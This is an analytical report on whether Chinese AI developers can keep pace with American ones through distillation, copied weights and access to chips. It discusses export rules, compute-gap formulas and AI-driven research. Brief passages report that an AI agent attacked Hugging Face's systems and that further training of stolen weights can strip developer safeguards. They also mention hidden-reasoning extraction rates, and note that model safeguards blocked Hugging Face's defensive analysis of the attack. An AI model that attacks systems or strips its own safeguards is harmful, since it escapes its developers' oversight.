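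The agencies gave little public evidence for that conclusion, and some of their dates conflict with the models' release dates. They say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, months after the original versions of R1 and V3, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions.

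*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) includes no reply from the three companies to Anthropic's accusation. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier suspicion about its use of OpenAI's models when the journal *Nature* reviewed its R1 paper in 2025. It said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but accepted that R1's base model had probably absorbed AI-generated text from the web.

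In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) report that China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. American companies do use it. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* quotes Elon Musk's court testimony that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. But Anthropic complained about fraudulent accounts and prohibited use as well as the technique.

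### How much does it explain?

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that an American official told Reuters Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. It also cites two people familiar with Chinese developers who disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

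Nobody outside the companies can directly measure how much distillation helps. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS still argues that distillation must be worthwhile, because these companies would otherwise be making "a remarkable strategic error". That is a good reason to think it helps, but it does not show how much.

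Lambert and his co-host, Florian Brand, accept that Chinese developers benefit from using the outputs of American models. But they argue that imitation mainly helps in an early stage of training, and that the strongest abilities now come from reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts. This requires difficult tasks, software environments for attempting them, and a reliable way to check whether the model succeeded. Lambert thinks American outputs might gain a developer a few months in one specialised area.

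The main dispute is over whether developers can also use an American model to grade the student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. CNAS lists this among the uses of distillation, and Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude for grading. Lambert replies that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, so grading them all with a leading American model would be extremely expensive and probably too slow. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which supports Lambert's argument because it is less than 1 per cent of what such a run would need.

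Lambert also doubts that the strongest model is always the best teacher. One of the best open sets of reasoning examples came from QwQ-32B, a fairly old model, and researchers have often failed to improve on it by using stronger teachers. Brand adds that if distillation were enough, anyone could catch up by distilling the leading Chinese open-weight models. Lambert has a stake in the debate, since he has worked on models trained partly by distillation and opposes broad restrictions on it. But the American newcomers' difficulties support his argument.

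### Attempts to stop it

American developers have made their models' outputs harder to collect. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* said early evidence suggested that new methods had left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI described its own measures in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to O'Shei, attempts in OpenAI's internal tests to extract a model's hidden reasoning from earlier messages succeeded 54 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. He objects that customers also need to see the reasoning, because it often gives the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong.

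Both companies are judging their own defences, and neither can count the attempts it fails to notice. If the defences hold and distillation is the main reason Chinese developers have kept up, those developers should fall further behind over the next year. Changes in their chip supply could make this test harder to interpret.

The law has moved more slowly. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though it can breach a company's terms of service. In April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum promising to help companies defend themselves, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish foreign distillers. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill, which will otherwise lapse in January 2027. A second, bipartisan bill would have the government write guidance on defending against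 distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). As of October, the United States had not put any of the accused companies on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

Stopping distillation might even help Chinese developers in the long run. According to Interconnects, the investor Kevin Xu argues that companies that depend on distillation will never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University gave a similar warning in 2024, after training an Alibaba model on answers from o1. Soviet chip engineers at Zelenograd had the same problem, but the comparison is imperfect because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek also publish original methods that American companies can learn from.

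## What would a rival gain from a copy of a model's weights?

A rival who copies a model's weights gets everything the model can do, whereas distillation transfers only part of it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up roughly 1.4 terabytes at about four bits each and fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Soviet engineers had to remake the B-29 part by part, but anyone who copies K3's file has a model exactly as good as the original.

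The copier also needs the program that specifies how the network fits together, because the weights are only a long list of numbers. Developers who release weights normally publish this program too. A thief would have to steal it as well or work it out.

A rival with the weights can train the model further, which costs far less than training one from scratch. Further training can improve the model's skills in a particular field or remove restrictions the developer trained into it. Other restrictions are separate from the weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5, and, as ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) points out, the developer could not supervise how they used it.

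A copy of the weights doesn't contain the training data, the training methods or any record of failed experiments. It also doesn't include the chips to run the model, the software for serving many users at once, or the developer's next model.

### What others did with published weights

Open-weight releases show how quickly others can use a copy when they have permission. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Microsoft was offering it to cloud customers nine days later. In February the American search company Perplexity released a version it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors.

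Reproducing R1's training took longer. DeepSeek had not published its data or training code, so Hugging Face started a project in late January to reconstruct them. By late May the project had used examples generated by R1 to match one of the small models DeepSeek had distilled from it, but had not yet reproduced R1 itself. A large company might have been faster than this small open project, but the weights clearly did not show how R1 had been trained.

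Kimi K3 spread even faster than R1. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026, eleven days after announcing the model, along with a technical report and three of its training tools (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Willison (2026) found seven companies already offering K3 that day through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, so free weights did not immediately make the model cheaper to use.

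A few days earlier, Lambert had said that K3's size might add a month before others could adapt it and use it at scale. His co-host, Florian Brand, replied that developers now give hosting companies the weights and the necessary software in advance. Brand was right about running the model, but he also expected adapting it to be very hard, because just loading the weights takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips.

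Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for running K3. That is far fewer than a developer needs to train such a model, and many companies and governments could afford them. Smaller models need much less hardware. According to the website Alpha Insights, one user in January 2026 ran Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, on two Mac Studio desktop computers at 24 tokens a second, or about two million a day. That is plenty for one person, but a country using a copied model throughout its economy would need a great many chips.

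### Why developers publish weights or keep them

A leading company can charge for access to its model, so publishing the weights would give away its main product. A follower has less to lose and may gain users. For example, Lambert thinks Alibaba's popular small models could bring developers to its cloud business. Published weights can also help other followers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open weights is narrowing the gap with the United States.

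Companies often change their minds about whether to release their models' weights. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models improved privacy, safety and the models themselves, because many outsiders could examine and build on them. By April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed and release open versions "eventually", according to Epoch AI. Baidu became more open in 2025, when it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek's example. Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed models in early 2026, but that July it announced that its largest new model would have open weights.

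Around the time of Alibaba's announcement, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in a speech in Shanghai, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Government support may therefore keep Chinese weights open for longer than business interests alone would.

Even published weights can come with conditions. A company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. MiniMax has also tightened its licences. Tencent has loosened its own, which used to bar anyone in the European Union, Britain or South Korea from using its models.

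Users have reason to want their own copy of a model's weights because no supplier can then refuse them service. After an AI agent attacked Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company tried to analyse the attack with GPT and Claude. Brand says the models' safeguards blocked the work, so Hugging Face used Z.ai's weaker GLM model instead.

### How well do companies guard their weights?

In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of security for model weights. At level 3, a company can keep out criminal groups. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to defend against governments. They judged that protecting weights from the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

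More than two years later, in December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still at level 3 or just below it. Faisal (2026) summarises the report in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* and notes that Reuters could not verify it. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in August the company had said that no leading developer, itself included, had good enough security for models as capable as Anthropic's.

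Anthropic has never promised in its published standards to stop every attacker. In May 2025 it introduced stronger protection for weights with Claude Opus 4, aimed at attackers other than states. That same month, it amended its policy so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. A later version of the policy recommends level 4 for the whole industry, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but in August 2026 Anthropic was still using its 2025 standard.

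Anthropic has still put considerable effort into security. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide programme that began in April because the Mythos model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused most new product features, and cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data.

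Stronger security would probably slow the company's research. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta cites Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security. According to Rosen, they would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and limit what employees can see. A company that did this alone might fall behind a less careful competitor. This may be why Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, wants the government to require better security, while Rosen wants it to share classified intelligence about threats.

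No theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because copying leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice a theft, or may choose not to disclose it. Weaker models have leaked. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model, and Mistral's chief executive said the company had made good progress since training it.

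Other incidents revealed security weaknesses but don't show that anyone could have reached the weights. In spring 2026, a few contractors used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission but took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI.

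### How long does a copy keep its value?

Suppose a rival's own models are *L* months behind, and it gets a copy of the leader's newest model running *t* months after its release. If the rival's own work continues at the same pace, the copy will be better than anything it can make for

*L* − *t*

months. A rival seven months behind that needs two months to steal the model and get it running gains five months. A theft before release would gain more.

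Open-weight releases reduce what a weak follower can gain by theft. Without them, a country three years behind would gain almost three years by the same calculation. But it can already download open-weight models, which were at most about nine months behind the frontier in early December 2026. With the same two-month delay, the stolen model would be better than the free ones for about seven months.

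The gain lasts longer if the rival can build on the copy. The frontier has recently advanced by about 14 ECI points a year, so seven months equals about eight points. Suppose a rival eight points behind gets a copy and then improves it by 10 points a year. After a year it is four points behind instead of the 12 it would have been without the copy, so it has kept the full eight-point gain.

That is probably optimistic, because leaders sometimes train a larger network from scratch, and old weights are of limited use for that. The rival could still use the copy to generate training examples, and no company could limit how many the rival collected or hide the model's reasoning. But the rival would need its own chips and training methods to turn those examples into a better model.

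A copy can also produce results that stay valuable after the model is outdated. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that threaten encryption, and said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If a stolen model could help a government repeat such a discovery, that government might read years of old messages even after the model was obsolete.

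If the copied model could do AI research, the rival's gain might fade faster or slower. If AI doubled the leader's pace to 28 points a year, a copy would fall eight points behind in three and a half months instead of seven. But the rival could also use the copy to develop a successor. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic already makes heavy use of Mythos 5 and a stronger, unreleased model for coding and other work, and sees signs that its models are getting faster at automated research. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi writes that it would be "extremely bad" if someone stole the unreleased model. How much research a thief could do with it would depend on how many copies the thief could run.

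### Copyable weights and scarce chips

One view is that weights make AI uniquely easy to copy. A government that stole the design of an atomic bomb still had to produce the plutonium. Anyone who copies a model's weights, however, gets the result of training without paying for it, and training is one of the most expensive parts of making a model.

Others argue that chips and know-how still decide who leads. Epoch AI argues that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and that a follower who instantly learned a rival's methods would still need months for a new training run. The American newcomers who struggle to match Chinese open-weight models are trying to make their own models rather than run copies. Their difficulty shows that having a model's weights is not enough to learn how to make one, but it does not show that a copy is of little use.

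Which view is right depends on what the rival wants. A small group of hackers may need only a few copies of the model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet sent to users. A state that wants to use AI across its whole economy, or take the lead in research, needs far more computing power, as well as people who can train the next model.

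Repeated thefts would help such a state more than a single one. If it could steal every new model within two months, it would stay no more than about two months behind while its access lasted. But, like the Soviet chip industry, it would have less reason to develop its own methods, and it would be poorly prepared if the leader discovered the thefts and stopped them.

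## Does unequal computing power keep followers behind in AI?

A rival that wants to train its own next model needs many chips, however good its methods are. Some of the best-known Chinese developers have far fewer than the American leaders. Epoch AI reports in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. It concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't fully keep up, because using their chips more efficiently is unlikely to make up a tenfold difference.

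### Doing more with fewer chips

A method that helps everyone equally leaves the tenfold gap in place, so followers need savings that the leaders don't get. They might find some by having better ideas, since a shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to look, and a risky idea takes less compute to try in a small training run than in a huge one. But testing ideas takes compute too, and AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. Some inventions, including the transformer, also save more compute at a larger scale, so they help the leaders more. Both the transformer and the first reasoning models came from companies with plenty of compute. Epoch AI therefore thinks that the leaders are more likely to out-invent the followers than the reverse.

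Copying the leaders' ideas helps followers, but probably not enough to make up for having less computing power. Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3 per cent when other firms working on similar technology did 10 per cent more research. Epoch AI accepts that market value is a poor substitute for training efficiency, but the effect is far smaller than a factor of ten.

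Distillation is more promising because it mostly helps whoever is behind. Epoch AI guesses that it could let a follower come close to a leader's broad abilities with several times less compute. Part of the evidence is that OpenAI's small models seem nearly as good as the large ones they learned from. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, although GPT-5-mini plausibly has several times fewer weights. But the small models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

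Epoch AI calls its evidence limited and does not rule out that a breakthrough could let a follower catch up. By its very rough estimate, DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1. That gap is between two fairly small companies. Alibaba and Tencent are much larger and presumably have more compute.

### How long a lag should a tenfold gap cause?

A simple formula converts a gap in compute into a gap in time. Suppose the leader's compute grows *g*-fold every year and the follower has 1/*k* of it. The leader had the follower's current amount *T* years ago, where *g*^*T* = *k*, so

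*T* = ln *k* / ln *g*

If *k* is 10 and *g* is 4.5, the lag is about 18 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, which would make the lag 17 months.

The measured lags are much shorter than the formula predicts. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, and in early December 2026 they were at most about nine months behind. The formula also overestimates the lag for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about a sixteenth of the training compute of GPT-5, which had come out three months earlier, though it describes its figure for GPT-5 as speculative. The formula gives a lag of more than 20 months, but Kimi K2 Thinking was about seven months behind on the ECI, because OpenAI's o3 had scored higher in April.

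Better methods probably explain much of the difference. The formula includes only compute, but developers also keep learning how to get more from it. Kimi K2 Thinking used a fifth as much training compute as GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, yet it scores 19 points higher. A follower who knows the latest methods can surpass the leader's old models with less training compute.

To include this effect, suppose that better methods multiply the value of each unit of compute by *a* every year, and that the follower learns each method *d* years after the leader. The lag becomes

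*T* = (ln *k* + *d* ln *a*) / (ln *g* + ln *a*)

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, both sides' compute grows fivefold a year, and, purely as an example, new methods triple the value of compute each year. A follower who learns every method immediately is ten months behind, and one who learns them six months late is nearly 13 months behind. The lag reaches the 17 months given by the simple formula only if the follower learns each method 17 months late.

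Distillation could account for some of the remaining difference. In the simple formula, a seven-month lag means the leader has about 2.6 times the follower's compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have to use it roughly four times as effectively to stay only seven months behind. That fits Epoch AI's guess that distillation is worth a several-fold increase in compute, so the short lags do not refute its argument that compute matters.

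Leaders and followers may also differ less in the compute they use to develop new models than in their budgets, because the leaders have more customers to serve. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold, so the leaders have to divide their compute between customers and research. The followers may be further behind than they appear on public tests, since they do worse on private ones.

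Compute does not guarantee a good model, either. Epoch AI estimates, again speculatively, that xAI trained Grok 4 with more than seven times the compute of GPT-5, but Grok 4 scores nearly three points lower.

### If the leaders slow down

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the compute used in frontier training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their computing power faster than the world as a whole, partly because they started with a small share of its chips. Epoch AI thinks they may have a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on total chip production. Developers have also been lengthening their training runs each year, but Epoch AI expects the runs to reach the longest duration that makes economic sense, about nine months, around 2027.

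If frontier compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the simple formula would put a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute 30 months behind instead of 17. The lag would be longer only because the leader's compute had taken longer to grow tenfold. The leader would still have ten times as much compute as the follower, so the follower would be no worse off by comparison.

### Cheaper AI and the rising price of the frontier

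In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a faster fall than the average.

Cheaper chips explain little of this, since computing performance per dollar has grown by only about 49 per cent a year since 2023. Most of the fall presumably comes from better models and software, and from competition that forces developers to cut prices.

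If costs fall 13-fold a year, something that costs ten times a follower's budget becomes affordable in about eleven months. This helps countries and companies that would be satisfied with last year's level. But it doesn't bring them to the frontier, because the leader gets the same savings and can spend them on a better model. The estimate also covers only the cost of using a model, not of developing one. The cost of training a frontier model is rising about 3.5-fold a year, so a follower with a fixed budget can afford a shrinking share of it.

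### What the United States allows

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, but has often changed the rules. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip for training and running models. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse such exports and began to consider each application separately (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

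The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, opposed looser controls. It calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than the country could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

China then limited the imports itself. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the Chinese government approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The United States had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

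Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, enough to buy only a small fraction of three million H200s. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

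Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this on 19 November through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the centre will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users. It also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

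The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that "significant" means more than 12 million units of an official performance measure. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which is far too few to train a frontier model but might be enough to run about a dozen copies of Kimi K3. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over linked data centres. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

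### What China makes, smuggles and rents

China cannot yet make enough chips to replace the ones it can't buy. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 its share could be around 1 per cent if it has no access to foreign memory.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the processor and supplies it with data very quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, as Chinese production grows. But it expects Nvidia to get nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply that year, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

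Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China by the time Nvidia was preparing to sell H200s there. The comparison uses the chips' rated performance, which may exceed what developers get in practice. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them.

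Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has far less computing power than the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Huawei site at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.5 million, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

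Smuggling makes up for part of the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total.

Trade records also suggest that restricted chips are reaching China through other countries. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. The servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. *No Red Flags* estimates that China has enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power.

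Large-scale smuggling seems very likely, because the server prices are hard to explain unless many of the servers were for AI. A mismatch in trade records does not prove smuggling, since China records where goods were made and other countries record where they sent them. Some of the servers in the 2026 figures could also have contained chips that Nvidia sold under licence.

The amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent is harder to estimate. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. The simple formula gives a lag of 15 months for this sevenfold gap. The real gap is smaller, because China's share leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, such as Malaysia.

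The November rule may change this quickly. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. But Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### Will the compute gap grow?

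A follower can add a great deal of compute every year and still fall further behind. If its compute grows *h*-fold a year and the leader's grows *g*-fold, the lag in the simple formula lengthens each year by

1 − ln *h* / ln *g*

years. If both grow fivefold, the lag stays the same. If the follower's compute grows only 2.5-fold, the lag lengthens by about five months a year.

In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed that the overall gap in computing power between American and Chinese companies had not changed much, which would explain why the capability gap had been fairly steady. But it had no good data on total budgets, and the gap in training compute had grown. It thought the capability gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of making more chips in China. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said the gap may be widening.

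Revenue matters as well as access to chips. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would struggle to buy as much compute even on an open market. A gigawatt data centre also takes about two years to build, so lifting the export controls would not close the gap at once. Eventually, China may learn to make far more chips, and the rules may change again.

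### AI models that do AI research

Compute could matter more if AI models do much of the research. A leader could then use its extra chips to train larger models and run more AI researchers, which would also be better than the follower's. Epoch AI points out that this could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

AI already does a substantial share of the work at the leading companies. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in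 February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure the effect on progress. According to Globaia's summary of METR's October 2026 estimate, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. The twofold estimate is uncertain, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR also found that the gains came mainly from AI helping human researchers rather than working alone.

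AI help for researchers takes a lot of compute. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. That is more than the roughly $350,000 a year that a junior researcher there earns, though OpenAI's own costs for the AI are presumably below list prices. A follower with a tenth of the compute could not give its researchers nearly as much help without taking chips away from training.

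Suppose a follower is eight ECI points behind and both sides have been gaining 14 points a year, so the lag is about seven months. AI then doubles the leader's pace but not the follower's. After a year, the follower is 22 points behind. The backward-looking lag has grown only to about nine months, because the leader gained those 22 points so quickly. But the forward-looking lag is now 19 months if the follower continues at its old pace. The backward-looking lag would not grow during the first seven months, so the usual estimates could miss a growing lead for some time.

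If the follower's pace also doubled seven months later, the lead would stop growing. The follower would remain seven months behind, but that gap would now equal 16 points instead of eight. A steady lag in months could therefore leave the follower with a much weaker model.

A lead may not keep growing, partly because experiments take time and compute however clever the researcher is. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, and AI makes the rest of their work ten times faster, research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast. This limits how far the leader can accelerate, but it limits the follower more, since the follower has fewer chips for experiments.

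AI also still seems much better at carrying out research than at coming up with the best ideas. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

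The newer models may have done better simply because they were more capable. But if AI is better at using known ideas than at finding new ones, it could help followers at least as much as leaders, since followers have more known ideas left to use. A follower's AI agents could read a leader's paper, write the code and run the experiments. They would need much less of the practice that human engineers get by failing.

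Results would also continue to leak, though it is hard to say how quickly. A leader that kept its best model for internal research would give rivals no outputs to distil and no product to study. If AI agents made most of the discoveries, departing employees might understand fewer of them. But agents leave written records of what they tried and why, and their research skill is in the weights, so an automated laboratory would turn much tacit knowledge into files that a spy could copy.

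A lasting increase in the leaders' advantage is therefore plausible but not yet visible in the data. The American lead on the Artificial Analysis index grew quickly in autumn 2026. This could be because AI was speeding up the leaders' research, or because several American releases came in a row, and the next Chinese models may narrow the lead again.
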